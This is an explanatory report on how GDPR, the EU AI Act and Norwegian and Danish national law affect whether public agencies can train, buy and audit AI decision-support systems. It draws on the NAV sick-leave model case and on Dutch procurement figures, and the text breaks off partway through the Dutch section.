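# Do data-protection rules push public agencies toward AI systems that are harder to inspect?

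## What data-protection law asks of an agency, and what inspecting an AI system takes

Data-protection law governs what organisations may do with information about identifiable people. The European Union's main statute is the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), which binds public agencies as well as companies. Agencies hold tax returns, medical histories, benefit claims and school results, often going back decades. Many agencies use, or would like to use, AI systems trained on such records.

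The people affected by an agency's AI systems, and the bodies that oversee the agency, have reason to ask how those systems work. Inspectability is how far the agency, an auditor or the public can examine a system's purpose, data, code, behaviour and results. It differs for each of these groups. For example, a supplier may let an agency's engineers test a product but give journalists no access to it.

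Critics of data-protection law argue that it unintentionally makes AI systems harder to inspect, and they describe three ways this happens. An agency that is unsure whether it may train a model on its own records buys an off-the-shelf system, which a supplier has trained on data from elsewhere and whose workings the supplier keeps secret. Several agencies may instead use federated learning, in which each site trains a shared model on its own records and sends out only model updates, so nobody can look through the whole training set. Or the agency uses synthetic data, artificial records generated to match the statistics of real ones, and an auditor who receives only those records may misjudge how the system affects actual people. All three routes are plausible. Whether agencies take them is a separate question from whether data protection is the reason, and the second question is much harder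 to settle.

### The GDPR, applied to one agency

Suppose a benefits agency pays housing and disability support. Its caseworkers can check only a small share of claims by hand, so the agency wants a model that scores each claim by how likely it is to contain an error. Caseworkers would check the highest-scoring claims first. The agency has ten years of claims and the results of earlier checks.

Nearly everything in those files is personal data, which the GDPR defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. *AI Meets the GDPR* (2025), a legal chapter from Cambridge University Press, explains that data with names replaced by codes stay under the GDPR as long as someone could reasonably single a person out from what remains. The trained model may count as personal data too, because an outsider can infer from some models whether a particular person was in the training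 set. Handing such a model to a third party, which may include an auditor, is then itself a use of personal data.

The GDPR permits a use of personal data only if it has one of six legal bases. Consent fits badly here, because a claimant who needs the money can hardly refuse, and public authorities may not rely on their "legitimate interests" when they carry out their tasks. In most cases, the agency must therefore rely on a public task laid down in legislation, and its lawyers have to find wording in the social-security statute that covers the plan. A duty to verify claims may well cover scoring a new claim, but it less clearly covers training a model on the closed files of people who stopped claiming years ago. *AI Meets the GDPR* recommends analysing data collection, training and use as separate operations, so an agency can have a legal basis for using a model but not for building it.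 The Norwegian welfare agency ran into this difficulty with a model for predicting sick leave.

Purpose limitation raises a related problem. An organisation that collected data for one purpose may not use them for an incompatible one, and claimants gave their details to get a claim decided. Whether training a model is compatible with that purpose depends partly on the context of collection and what claimants could reasonably expect. Ireland's Data Protection Commission notes in its *Principles of Data Protection* that further use for research or statistics does not count as incompatible. This exception would help the agency study error in general, but it would help much less with the model. The GDPR's recitals describe statistical work as work whose results do not support decisions about particular people, and the agency wants the model's scores for such decisions.

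Data minimisation is the rule that an agency may collect, use and keep only the data it needs for its purpose. Developers often cannot say in advance which variables will predict error, so they ask for all of them. *AI Meets the GDPR* suggests removing variables that add little. It also calls federated learning a viable alternative to pooling training data in one place, and lists synthetic data as a possible substitute for real records, though it warns that the software that generates synthetic data must itself be trained on personal data. Ordinary legal advice therefore gives some support to two of the critics' three routes. But the chapter presents federated learning and synthetic data as options, so an agency remains free to choose something an auditor can examine more easily.

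Stricter rules cover special category data, such as data on health, ethnic origin and religion. Article 9 of the GDPR forbids their use unless an exception applies. For an agency, the exception is often a law that serves a substantial public interest and includes safeguards. The disability files fall under this article. So would any data on ethnic origin that the agency might use to check whether its model wrongly flags one group more than another. EU legislators widened a narrow permission for this use in 2026.

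Agencies are drawn to buying AI systems because of how the GDPR divides responsibility. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. *AI Meets the GDPR* gives the example of a company that trains a model and supplies it to a bank, which uses it to score loan applicants. The company is the controller for the training data. The bank is the sole controller for its customers' data, even if the company keeps some influence over how the algorithm works. If the company computes the scores for the bank on its own machines, it also becomes a processor. A benefits agency that buys a system is in the same position as the bank. The supplier is responsible for the training data, but the agency must still find a legal basis for scoring claimants and fulfil all of a controller's duties to them.

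Other parts of the GDPR push towards easier inspection. Before a high-risk use, the controller must write an impact assessment, describing the processing, arguing that it is necessary and proportionate, and setting out the risks to people and the measures against them. If the risk would stay high despite those measures, the controller must consult the regulator before starting. The GDPR does not generally require the controller to publish the assessment, but it is a dated document that an auditor can ask for.

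Claimants also have a right to know what data the agency uses, for what purpose and on what legal basis. Where a decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects, the agency must also give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". A caseworker stands between the benefits model and the decision, but this exempts the agency from this last duty only if the caseworker has real influence and doesn't just routinely pass on the model's result. Lawyers still dispute whether a claimant can demand an explanation of an individual result or only a general account of the system. Even a right to an individual explanation would show claimants only their own cases, and nobody can work out error rates from a single case.

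Some public uses fall under other rules. In the EU, Directive 2016/680 applies when police and prosecutors investigate or prosecute crime, so it covers a suspected benefit fraud once they take up the case. Regulation 2018/1725 covers the EU's own institutions. In the United States, the Privacy Act of 1974 covers records that federal agencies retrieve by a person's name or other identifier, while other laws mostly govern state and local agencies.

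### Levels of access

How much someone can learn about the claims model depends on their access to it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor chooses inputs, runs them through the system and studies the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output. With white-box access, the auditor can see the whole model, including its parameters (the numbers it learned in training), and can retrain it. Outside-the-box access provides information from outside the model, such as source code, training data, documentation, deployment details and the developer's own test results.

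Having one of these does not necessarily give a person the others. Someone with all the parameters still cannot evaluate the training data, and the training data alone is not enough to run a query.

Auditors of public agencies often receive data about a model's decisions but no access to the model itself. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) therefore distinguishes aggregate statistics from individual records, and records that include the model's outputs from records that don't. Combining these distinctions with the typology of Casper and colleagues gives five levels of access that suit the benefits agency.

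| What the examiner gets | What it can reveal | What it leaves hidden | Who might get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents only | Stated purpose, variables, the agency's reasons, risks it foresaw | Whether the system behaves as described | Auditors; the public, if the agency publishes or must disclose |
| Aggregate results | Error rates for the groups somebody counted | Causes, uncounted groups, mistakes in the counting | Parliament, press and public |
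| Querying the model | How a score moves when one input changes | Where the behaviour comes from; how common such cases are among real claimants | Agency staff; auditors, if the supplier agrees |
| Individual records with outputs | Whom the model flagged; error rates the examiner recalculates | Design choices, and the reasons for them | The agency; bodies with legal powers; approved researchers |
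| Code, parameters and training data | How the model computes a score and what it learned from | What caseworkers do with the score, unless deployment records come too | Whoever built it; auditors under confidentiality |

Aggregate results can be very informative. For example, an agency could publish a confusion matrix for each group, a table that counts the model's correct and wrong positive and negative predictions. The tables might show that the model flagged 500 of 10,000 correct claims from people born in the country and 300 of 2,000 correct claims from people born abroad. The rates are 5 and 15 per cent, so a foreign-born claimant who did nothing wrong is three times as likely to face a check, though a reader cannot tell why. However, the agency learns that a claim was correct only by checking it. Unless it checks a random sample of the claims that the model did not flag, the counts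 for those claims, which fill half of the matrix, are guesses, and an outsider who sees only the totals cannot tell.

An auditor who can query the system can test for causes more directly, by submitting the same invented claim twice and changing only the nationality. If the score changes, that is direct evidence that nationality affects it. If it doesn't, nationality may still affect the score indirectly, through the postcode or the language of the form. Casper and colleagues point out that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still have undesirable biases in its underlying reasoning. They add that the findings depend on which inputs the auditor thinks of, and that a developer who knows the test can adjust the outputs on the test cases.

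*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, because querying a system yields concrete evidence about it, works for any type of model, and carries less risk than deeper access. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, since black-box access can be necessary for an audit without being enough for a rigorous one. Public agencies have good reason to insist on at least this level of access, and a benefits office that has seen only a supplier's documents does not have it.

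Individual records let an examiner redo the agency's calculations and look at groups that the agency never counted. Data protection also restricts these records most, because a claim history is personal data, while source code mostly is not. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and one predicting healthcare coverage, to test how accurately an auditor could estimate disparities between groups. Minimising or anonymising the individual records could greatly increase the error, even though this is one of the simplest tasks in auditing. A privacy measure can therefore damage an audit even when the agency cooperates.

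Much of Casper and colleagues' case for white-box access concerns attacks that exploit the internal gradients of large neural networks, or retraining that reveals their dormant capabilities. A claims model might be a weighted sum of forty variables. For a model like that, outside-the-box material such as the training data probably matters more. The data could show, for example, that caseworkers used to check some neighbourhoods far more often than others, in which case the model has learned where the agency looked as well as where the errors were. Queries alone would be unlikely to reveal this.

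The levels also help in judging an agency's reasons for refusing access. Documents, code and aggregate results contain little personal data, apart from tables with very small groups, so the GDPR is seldom a good reason to withhold them. Parameters are harder to judge because some models leak personal data from their training. The GDPR applies in full to individual records and training data. The obstacle to deep access that Casper and colleagues discuss at most length is the risk of leaking a developer's model or trade secrets, which would exist even if the system had never processed personal data.

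### What the AI Act adds, and from when

The EU's second relevant law is the AI Act of 2024. *Introduction to Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection*, a training text for data-protection professionals, explains that the GDPR regulates what organisations do with personal data, while the AI Act regulates the technology and is modelled on product-safety law. The Act's duties fall mainly on providers, who develop a system or put their name on it, and on deployers, who use it. A benefits agency that builds its own model is both, while one that buys a system is a deployer unless it modifies the system or its purpose in a way that makes it the provider.

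The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, and the claims model is one. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives an almost identical example, a system that looks for irregularities or signs of fraud in benefit applications and flags some for investigation. That system is high-risk even though a human case handler takes over, because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. A tool that only identifies which team should handle an application is not high-risk.

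The provider of such a system must write technical documentation with a fixed minimum content, which smaller firms may supply in simplified form. The documentation goes to national authorities and the bodies that assess conformity, not to the public. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can request documentation through the national market surveillance authority, which supervises AI products. A public agency that deploys the system must also assess its impact on fundamental rights, and may reuse parts of its GDPR impact assessment.

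Under the AI Act's *Article 49*, the provider of a high-risk system must register itself and the system in an EU database, and a public authority that uses the system must register that use. Entries for policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a section that the public cannot see. A provider must also register a system that falls under the Act's list of high-risk uses but that the provider judges not to be high-risk. The Commission proposed abolishing this last duty in 2025. Legislators kept it in the text they adopted in 2026 but reduced the information required, according to the law-firm briefing Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). None of these duties gives outside researchers access to the model or the records.

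Most of these rules do not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists by purpose, including benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that is a regulated product or a safety component of one. The Parliament and Council attributed the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

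A high-risk system already in service on the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly. If it is intended for public authorities, however, it must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also shows this deadline. A benefits agency that launches its model in early 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could therefore run it for more than three years without the high-risk documentation.

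The registration duty in Article 49 lies outside the sections that the amendment postponed, and Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* records it as in force since 2 August 2026. But the amendment did postpone the rules that define a high-risk system, so the most natural reading is that the agency has no high-risk system to register before December 2027. Until then, an auditor who wants documents on a benefits model has to rely on the GDPR, above all the impact assessment, and on national law.

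### Four questions about cause

Suppose the benefits agency ends up with a system that nobody outside the supplier can examine, and officials blame the GDPR. They may be right, and four questions help to check.

The agency might have had a more inspectable option, such as building a simple model itself, choosing a supplier willing to disclose its code, or letting auditors work on the real files in a secure research environment, a controlled computer system in which approved people analyse sensitive records without taking them away. These count as alternatives only if the agency could have used them. An office without a data scientist could not have built its own model, and an agency could not have chosen a transparent bid if no firm submitted one.

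Records made at the time can show whether the agency rejected that option for a data-protection reason. These include the impact assessment, the tender file, the legal advice and any letters from the regulator. Explanations that officials offer afterwards deserve less weight, because protecting privacy is a more respectable reason than lack of money or skill. The lack of a recorded reason proves little either way, since few agencies write down options they never seriously considered.

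An agency's minutes can record a rejection as "because of GDPR" whether the law required it, the agency was unsure what the law allowed, or it refused out of habit. *AI Meets the GDPR* notes that the GDPR's provisions are deliberately open-ended so that they can outlast particular technologies, and a cautious lawyer reading an open-ended text will often advise against going ahead. If the social-security statute contains nothing that covers training, only the legislature can help. If nobody knows whether it does, a regulator's guidance might be enough. If the agency refuses because it has always refused, its managers are the ones who can fix that.

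The hardest question is whether the result would have been the same without the rule, because the answer depends on something that did not happen and there are strong rival explanations. *Challenges in AI Public Procurement* compares Germany, Italy and Spain. In Germany and Spain, legal protection of trade and business secrets limits transparency. Italian authorities often award technology contracts without competition on "technical" grounds, and risk dependence on one vendor. In all three countries, sellers know far more about the product than buyers do. One practical test is to look at what the same agency buys when no personal data are involved. If its software for forecasting heating costs in public buildings is as hard to inspect as its claims model, the GDPR is unlikely to be the reason in either case.

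## Finding out whether the agency may train a model on its own records

Training a model and using it each need their own justification, because they involve different people, different amounts of data and different consequences. To score a new claim, the benefits agency opens the file of someone who has just asked for money and expects to be checked, whereas to train the scoring model it opens the files of many thousands of people, most of whom want nothing more from the agency and will gain nothing from the result. Skjærpe and Wieland (2021) made this point in *Regelverksutvikling som del av tjenesteutvikling*, addressed to a council of Norwegian agency directors on behalf of NAV, Norway's labour and welfare agency, which was then facing this problem with a model of its own.

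### The legal test, step by step

The lawyers start with the statute that sets out the agency's public task and decide whether its wording covers training a model. Datatilsynet's *Sluttrapport fra sandkasseprosjektet med NAV* (2022), a report by Norway's data-protection authority, explains that the law need not name the exact operation, but people must be able to foresee how an authority will use their data. The more an operation intrudes on them, the clearer the law must be. By that standard, a duty to verify claims is weak support for training a model on ten years of closed files.

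The agency next has to consider whether the new use of the data is compatible with the purpose for which it collected them. The GDPR tells it to weigh the link between the two purposes, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive they are, how the new use could affect people, and safeguards such as replacing names with codes. For the benefits agency, these factors conflict. Catching errors is close to deciding claims correctly, but people who described an illness to get support had little choice about it, so two competent lawyers could disagree. A committee report of Norway's parliament, Stortinget, justifies an explicit rule for several pension bodies on the grounds that compatibility would otherwise depend on an assessment of each case.

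An agency that gets this far must still show that it needs the data. It might be able to train on anonymous records or a sample, or leave out the free-text notes. Developers often can't tell whether these options would work before testing them, so the agency may need a small pilot to find out what data the full project requires.

A necessary use can still be disproportionate, so the agency has to weigh the intrusion on the people in the files against the public benefit. The result depends heavily on what the agency counts as an intrusion. One view is that handling someone's diagnosis for a new purpose already intrudes on that person. Another is that a use intrudes only if it has consequences for the person, and that training a model on a former claimant's file has none. The Norwegian authority leans towards the first view and the Danish one towards the second.

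Processing special category data also requires an exception under Article 9. NAV relied on the exception for social-security law, which also needs support in national law, so vague wording in the statute weakens both the agency's legal basis and its claim to the exception.

An agency's options after failing a step depend on which step it failed. If it planned to use more data than it needs, it can drop some variables and try again. If the statute doesn't cover training, no redesign that still uses personal data will help.

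### NAV's model for predicting sick leave

NAV administers about a third of Norway's state budget, according to Andresen and Nygaard (2026) in *Menneske og maskin*. Norway is outside the EU but applies the GDPR as a member of the European Economic Area.

When someone in Norway has been on sick leave for 26 weeks, NAV must hold a meeting with that person, the employer and the doctor who certified the leave, unless the meeting is "obviously unnecessary". NAV has to decide in week 17 whether to hold the meeting, before it knows whether the person will have recovered by week 26. It suspected that it was holding too many of these meetings, so it developed a machine-learning model to predict how long each absence would last. In an early design, the adviser at the local office would see the prediction with three factors that pointed to a longer absence and three that pointed to a shorter one, along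 with the views of the employer and the person on leave, and would then decide whether a meeting was needed.

NAV took the model to Datatilsynet's regulatory sandbox, where the authority gives selected projects free, non-binding advice. The model was almost ready for use by then, and NAV had done thorough legal work.

Datatilsynet accepted that existing law could give NAV a legal basis for using predictions as decision support. The National Insurance Act requires NAV to judge whether a meeting is needed, and other provisions let it collect information for its tasks and require it to clarify a case before deciding. NAV argued that it needed no special permission for the method, provided that the method was proportionate and used no more data than necessary.

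Datatilsynet concluded that a legal basis for developing the model was "doubtful", though it did not say that none existed. The same provisions concern a meeting in a particular case, while training would use far more data, about people who were no longer on sick leave. Much of it was health data: diagnoses, past absences and free text from sick notes. Datatilsynet thought that the provisions, read naturally, did not permit this, and that such an intrusive operation needed clear permission.

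In its summary, Datatilsynet wrote that NAV has a legal basis for using the model. In its full reasoning, it added that NAV may use the model only if it also had a legal basis for developing it. The doubt about training therefore also applied to using the finished model. The decision formally remained with NAV, which as controller had to judge the law for itself. But few agencies would launch a system after the authority that can fine them had expressed doubts in writing.

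In the sandbox, NAV wanted to check the model's fairness by comparing how it treated different groups, such as men and women, age groups and people with different diagnoses. It regarded holding an unnecessary meeting as a less serious error than failing to hold a needed one, since the statute makes the meeting the default. Datatilsynet distinguished between testing with information that the model already used and bringing in new information only for the test. The second needs its own legal assessment, and people on sick leave might reasonably not expect it. Datatilsynet did not fully resolve this conflict between privacy and fairness. It mentioned anonymous or synthetic data as a possibility but did not examine it in depth.

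Datatilsynet also pointed out that NAV's advisers make thousands of such judgments every day, and that any discrimination in them is hidden in the routine work of local offices. Using a model would make that discrimination measurable. Leaving the decision entirely to people avoids an opaque algorithm, but it does not make the decisions easier to inspect.

NAV planned to explain the model more fully than the law clearly required. Because an adviser would make the decision, the GDPR's special duties for fully automated decisions probably did not apply, though Datatilsynet warned that busy advisers might come to accept every prediction. NAV planned to explain to advisers how the model worked in general and give them reasons in each case. It could not usefully show how a hundred variables had contributed, so it would have to group them and choose the main ones. It wanted to tell people on sick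 leave in advance which variables the model used and that they could object to the prediction. It also considered regulators entitled to an explanation. By the levels of access described earlier, the system would have been fairly easy to inspect, because NAV held the code and the training data and had thought about who needed to understand what. The law therefore cast doubt on the kind of system that critics of opaque AI would like agencies to build.

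### What Norway has done about it

Norway's legislators had seen the problem before Datatilsynet wrote its report. A Stortinget committee report from the 2020–2021 session describes a proposal to let the Norwegian Public Service Pension Fund and three other pension and insurance bodies reuse benefit data for statistics, analysis and "testing and development of IT systems". NAV was left for later because, according to the report, the scope and nature of its data called for a broader approach and a separate consultation. That was reasonable, since NAV holds far more information about people than a pension fund does, but it left NAV with less clarity than the other four bodies about using its data.

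As a pandemic measure, Regjeringen, the Norwegian government, also drafted a regulation that would let NAV use personal data, including health data, to develop and test IT systems in exceptional cases. NAV would have to show that synthetic or anonymous data would not be adequate, and document each use. The trade union FO, which represents social workers, objected that only the staff handling a case should see such sensitive information, and that developers should work only with synthetic or anonymous data. A later bill, Regjeringen's *Endringer i sosialtjenesteloven, folketrygdloven og trygderettsloven*, took up the same idea. A rule for exceptional cases fits machine learning badly, since training normally uses large numbers of real records. NAV did not rely on this rule in the sandbox.

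The National Audit Office of Norway's *The use of artificial intelligence in the central government* (2024) contrasts the pension fund, which has a clear legal basis for processing personal data, with NAV, whose legal basis was still unresolved more than two years after Datatilsynet had raised the issue. Both answer to the same ministry and work under the same GDPR, so the difference came from Norwegian legislation.

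More recently, the government has begun drafting legal permissions for other agencies. In the 2025–2026 session, Kommunal- og distriktsdepartementet's *Endringar i bustøttelova* proposed to let the Housing Bank, which pays housing support, use personal data to test, run and develop its IT systems. The bill has reached at least the committee stage, as Stortinget's *Innstilling fra kommunal- og forvaltningskomiteen om Endringar i bustøttelova* shows. A second bill from Regjeringen, in the police and immigration field, covers developing and testing "information systems", which according to the bill include decision-support models and systems that use machine learning. Finanstilsynet, the financial supervisor, sought a similar rule for itself in a consultation paper of 1 June 2026, *Forslag til endringer i Finanstilsynsloven*.

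A lawyer could still argue about whether "developing an IT system" in these rules includes training a model on past cases, so the explanation in the police and immigration bill is useful. The Housing Bank may use personal data for development only if anonymous or fictitious data cannot serve the purpose. This data-protection rule explicitly steers the agency towards artificial records. The agency can still use real records, but it must be able to explain why it needs them.

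None of these three proposals covers NAV. In April 2026, Andresen and Nygaard wrote that NAV did not necessarily have the legal, organisational and professional framework for AI-based decision support in assessing people's needs. They had tested a research prototype with NAV advisers and deliberately discussed some functions that current rules would not allow. In its privacy statement, NAV says it uses personal data to develop and improve systems, relying mainly on statutes such as the National Insurance Act. The statement is too general to show whether this includes training models.

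### How common the problem is

Other Norwegian agencies have had difficulty too. The Norwegian auditors looked at about 200 agencies and state-owned companies, nearly all of the central government, and found that fewer than half had any experience with AI, even under a broad definition that included simple software robots. They then sent a survey to 143 contact persons at agencies that did have experience, and 78 per cent replied. Around 40 per cent of those who replied, or roughly 45 people, found it difficult to safeguard privacy when developing AI.

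That figure could overstate or understate the problem. Some of the 45 presumably finished their projects despite the difficulty, but the survey did not include agencies that dropped their plans on legal advice before gaining any experience. About half of the respondents reported trouble with data access or quality, and the auditors counted lack of competence among the greatest obstacles. All of the data end in 2023.

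The National Audit Office of Norway also noted that the finance and health ministries, which had worked on clearer legal bases for their agencies, had some of the highest numbers of AI projects. Agencies under the health ministry reported 111 systems and those under the finance ministry 66. The auditors did not claim that the laws caused this. Hospitals also have rich registers, established research groups and instructions from their ministry to adopt AI. Since 2014, the tax administration has run its own model to predict errors in tax deductions and help staff choose which returns to check. The benefits agency would like to do something similar with claims.

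Agencies told the auditors that even when a clear statute gave them a general legal basis, they struggled with compatibility, necessity and proportionality in each project.

Denmark had a similar experience with a programme that paid municipalities and regions to try out AI. The Agency for Digital Government's *Knowledge Assessment of Projects of the Danish National Artificial Intelligence Uptake Fund* (2021) draws on interviews with the managers of the first 15 projects, in fields from cancer treatment to mail sorting. The managers saw uncertainty about how to interpret the GDPR as the biggest challenge, particularly its rules on using data for a purpose other than the original one. They were describing their own difficulties a year into the work, and nobody checked whether the law was in fact unclear on each point.

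Just over half of the Danish projects also lacked technical access to data in existing systems. Some of those systems were not built to export data, and in other cases the authority had to pay a supplier for access to its own records. Zealand University Hospital had trouble getting data out of its electronic health-record system. Authorities that have to pay a supplier lost control of their data through a purchase they made years earlier, and no privacy rule, including the GDPR, requires the payment.

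The programme eventually covered 40 projects. The Agency for Digital Government's *Signature projects with artificial intelligence in the regions and municipalities* reports that 22 had finished and six were fully in use at the time of the 2024 evaluation. Data problems had affected 79 per cent of projects and regulatory problems 68 per cent. At least 47 per cent must have had both, so one cannot tell from the percentages which problem held a project back.

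### Denmark's different answer

The Danish data-protection authority, Datatilsynet, agrees with its Norwegian namesake that training and use need separate assessment, but disagrees about which is harder to justify. According to the Danish chapter of Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a legal guide, the Danish authority treats training as a separate purpose from the one for which the agency collected the data, so as a rule it needs support in national or EU law. The authority considers training generally not intrusive, because it has no direct consequences for the people whose data the agency uses, so a fairly general provision can be enough. It considers using a model to produce predictions or draft decisions normally intrusive, which means that use needs a clear and precise provision. The Danish authority's guidance, *The use of artificial intelligence by public authorities*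 (2023), also discusses the national rule on research and statistics as a possible basis for training.

A model like NAV's might therefore have been easier to develop in Denmark but harder to launch, although the health data could have changed the Danish authority's conclusion too. The two authorities applied the same regulation to the same kind of project but found the main obstacle at different stages. An official who says that "the GDPR" forbids training is leaving out the large role of national law and interpretation.

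Danish ministries have responded with executive orders, which a minister can issue under an existing act. One order allows a public body to use AI to check whether applications for a disability allowance include enough documentation. Chambers reports that the Danish authority considered this use intrusive but lawful because the order specified the purpose, the categories and sources of data, the retention period, and the safeguards. The order for the Danish Working Environment Authority has the same structure and covers development as well as use. These orders also make the systems easier to inspect, because an outsider can read in a public legal text what data a system uses and why.

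The Danish government also proposed a single legal basis for all public authorities to develop and use AI, excluding sensitive data and data on criminal offences. The 2026 election halted the bill. The Chambers chapter doubts that such a general rule would be precise enough for intrusive uses. Because the rule excludes sensitive data, it would also do little for a benefits agency whose files are full of medical information.

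### Prohibition, missing legislation and uncertainty

When a project stops "because of data protection", the agency may have met one of three obstacles, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

A plan is prohibited when a rule excludes it and the agency can point to that rule. Examples would be training on health records when no exception under Article 9 applies or, under the proposed rule for the Housing Bank, using real records when fictitious ones would do. The agency then has to change the plan, for instance by removing the health data or anonymising the records. Anyone who thinks the rule is wrong has to persuade the legislature, which for the GDPR means the EU's. Neither the NAV report nor the Danish evaluations describe an authority flatly prohibiting an agency from training a model.

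Legislation is missing when the GDPR would allow the use but national law doesn't support it. This best describes NAV's position, and the pension fund shows that parliament can fill the gap. Datatilsynet wanted a law partly for democratic reasons, since the legislative process brings studies and public consultation. That process takes time, though. Skjærpe and Wieland recalled that during the pandemic NAV saw new schemes designed, adopted and running within weeks, but without consultation, and some schemes missed the people they were meant for. The Danish executive orders look like a sensible middle course for a well-defined system. The Norwegian government's 2020 AI strategy called for a review of legislation that hinders useful AI, but the auditors found that nobody had carried it out. The digitalisation ministry thought each ministry should assess its own laws.

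Uncertainty is a separate problem, because the law may already allow the project but nobody in the agency is confident enough to say so. Skjærpe and Wieland included this among NAV's difficulties, noting that agencies often lack the competence to interpret the rules and use the discretion they allow. Guidance, shared legal expertise and published answers to recurring questions might solve this problem, but more legislation would not. The National Audit Office of Norway recommended that the ministry work towards a unified interpretation.

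Only five government projects had received guidance through the Norwegian sandbox by the time of the audit. The auditors interviewed two of the agencies, and one complained that it had not received an answer to its original question. In *Høringssvar fra Arbeids- og velferdsdirektoratet til ny lov om kunstig intelligens* (2025), its response to the planned Norwegian AI law, NAV warned that results from early sandbox projects may become the accepted answer even though the understanding of the law was immature at the time. It asked for a way to revise such results, and described the existing sandbox as hard to get into and not always flexible.

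The NAV case shows how easy it is to confuse these obstacles. Datatilsynet called the legal basis doubtful, but said that its view was guidance and left the decision to NAV. It therefore remained uncertain whether legislation was missing. An agency that treats such an answer as a ban may be acting prudently, but it should record that it chose to stop. Otherwise, an auditor who later finds only the words "not permitted" in the file will wrongly attribute the decision to a legal ban.

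### What became of the blocked projects

If data-protection law pushes agencies towards closed products, some agencies whose projects were blocked should have bought one instead. The Norwegian and Danish records show no such purchases, but they don't rule them out, because nobody tracked what the agencies did after their projects stopped.

The best-documented outcome is that no model goes into use. The National Audit Office of Norway found major agencies that had worked on their own models for several years but had none in operation. *Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector in Norway* (2024), a study that included 19 interviews and a survey of 200 public bodies, found that few projects involving personal data had reached production and that agencies often paused or ended them. In such cases, people presumably keep making the decisions as before.

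There is some evidence that agencies use simpler methods. More than half of the AI systems in the Norwegian audit used only simple models, and Andresen and Nygaard describe a basic rule-based tool that NAV uses to sort new jobseekers into suggested levels of support. But that tool does a different job from the sick-leave model, so it can't count as a replacement for it. Agencies also choose simple models because they are cheap and work well enough. In the audit's case studies, the documentation did not clearly explain why developers had chosen one model over another, so it is hard to tell whether their reasons were legal or practical.

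The auditors named buying off-the-shelf systems as the alternative to building, but said it often fails because there are few suppliers, the products do not fit the agency's task, and extensive testing is needed. Their study covered the use of products such as ChatGPT only if an agency had adapted them or built them into another system, so it would not have included an agency that gave up on its own model and bought a general assistant for its staff.

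An agency that buys a tool can face the same legal question. The Norwegian Data Protection Authority examined DAM, a supplier's tool that helps public bodies with archiving and record-keeping. As with NAV, it found that public bodies had a legal basis for using the tool, but that it was uncertain whether they could let it keep learning from personal data. That uncertainty goes away if the agency anonymises the data first, or if the product arrives fully trained and never learns from the agency's cases. The law thus gives a cautious agency an incentive to choose a product whose training data it has never seen. Dutch figures for bought and self-built systems are more informative about whether agencies act on that incentive than anything from Norway or Denmark.

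## Deciding whether to build the system or buy it

Suppose the benefits agency gives up its own claims model and considers buying one that a software company has trained on claims from other countries. The agency's ten years of closed files would not be used for training, so its lawyers would no longer need a legal provision that covers that use. For an agency in NAV's position, buying the model removes the step whose legal basis the Norwegian authority found doubtful.

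### What a purchase changes in law

An agency that buys a model must still do the rest of the legal work. It is still the controller of its claimants' data, so scoring their claims needs the same legal basis and impact assessment as it would with a model of its own. The Dutch interior ministry took the same position on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) in *Overheidsbreed standpunt generatieve AI*, telling parliament that a public body stays responsible for its data and results even when it outsources the work.

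The GDPR does not let public agencies shift all responsibility to a supplier, but officials do not always see it that way. For *Overheidsbrede Monitor Generatieve AI*, a study by the Dutch research organisation TNO, Hoekstra, Bruijne and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people involved in government projects with generative AI. One complained that many administrators find it easy to give Microsoft a bag of money and shift all responsibility to the company.

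An agency that buys a system may still have to train it. A model trained on foreign claims may fit the local rules badly, and the Dutch government told parliament in Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2024) that an agency will often have to train an AI system further on its own data. The agency then needs the legal basis for training that it was trying to do without. If the supplier does the training on the agency's behalf, the supplier also becomes a processor with access to the files.

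The supplier may have its own legal problems with training data, and these are hard for the agency to discover. Members of the Dutch parliament asked whether the government could guarantee that none of its AI systems had been trained on illegally obtained data. The state secretary replied that such data did not meet the government's conditions, but acknowledged concerns about how developers had complied with privacy and copyright law, and gave no guarantee.

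The AI Act creates a separate incentive to buy, even when the system contains no personal data. Most of the Act's duties fall on providers, so an agency that builds a high-risk model takes on far more work than an agency that only uses one built by someone else.

### Checking a bought model on the agency's own files

Before using the product, the agency should find out whether it works on the agency's own claimants. The obvious test is to run it on a few thousand closed claims that caseworkers have already checked and count the errors, in total and for each group. But these are the same files that the agency was unsure it could use for training. If the statute covers only the handling of current claims, it may cover neither training nor testing. The agency would then lose both its own model and the best way to check the replacement, and would have to rely on the supplier's test results, which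 come from other people under other benefit rules.

Testing should usually be easier to justify than training because it needs fewer records and produces error rates, which support a decision about the product rather than about any claimant. The GDPR's favourable treatment of statistics therefore fits testing better than training a model that will score individuals, though a regulator might disagree. The agency can keep the old claims on its own machines if the supplier's software runs there, but has to send them to the supplier if the product runs only on the supplier's servers.

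An agency that can't use closed files could run the model on incoming claims for a few months without showing caseworkers the scores, then compare the scores with what the caseworkers found. This also needs a legal basis, but it involves people whose claims the agency is already handling. If the agency skips this test too, its first evidence of errors will come from people the model has already affected.

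### What Dutch agencies build and buy

The best count of bought and self-built systems comes from *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), an inventory by the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer). The court asked 70 central government organisations to list the AI systems they were using, were testing or had tested in the previous five years. All of them replied, and they listed 433 systems. Of these, 120 were in use, 167 were being tested, 141 had ended and five had an unknown status.

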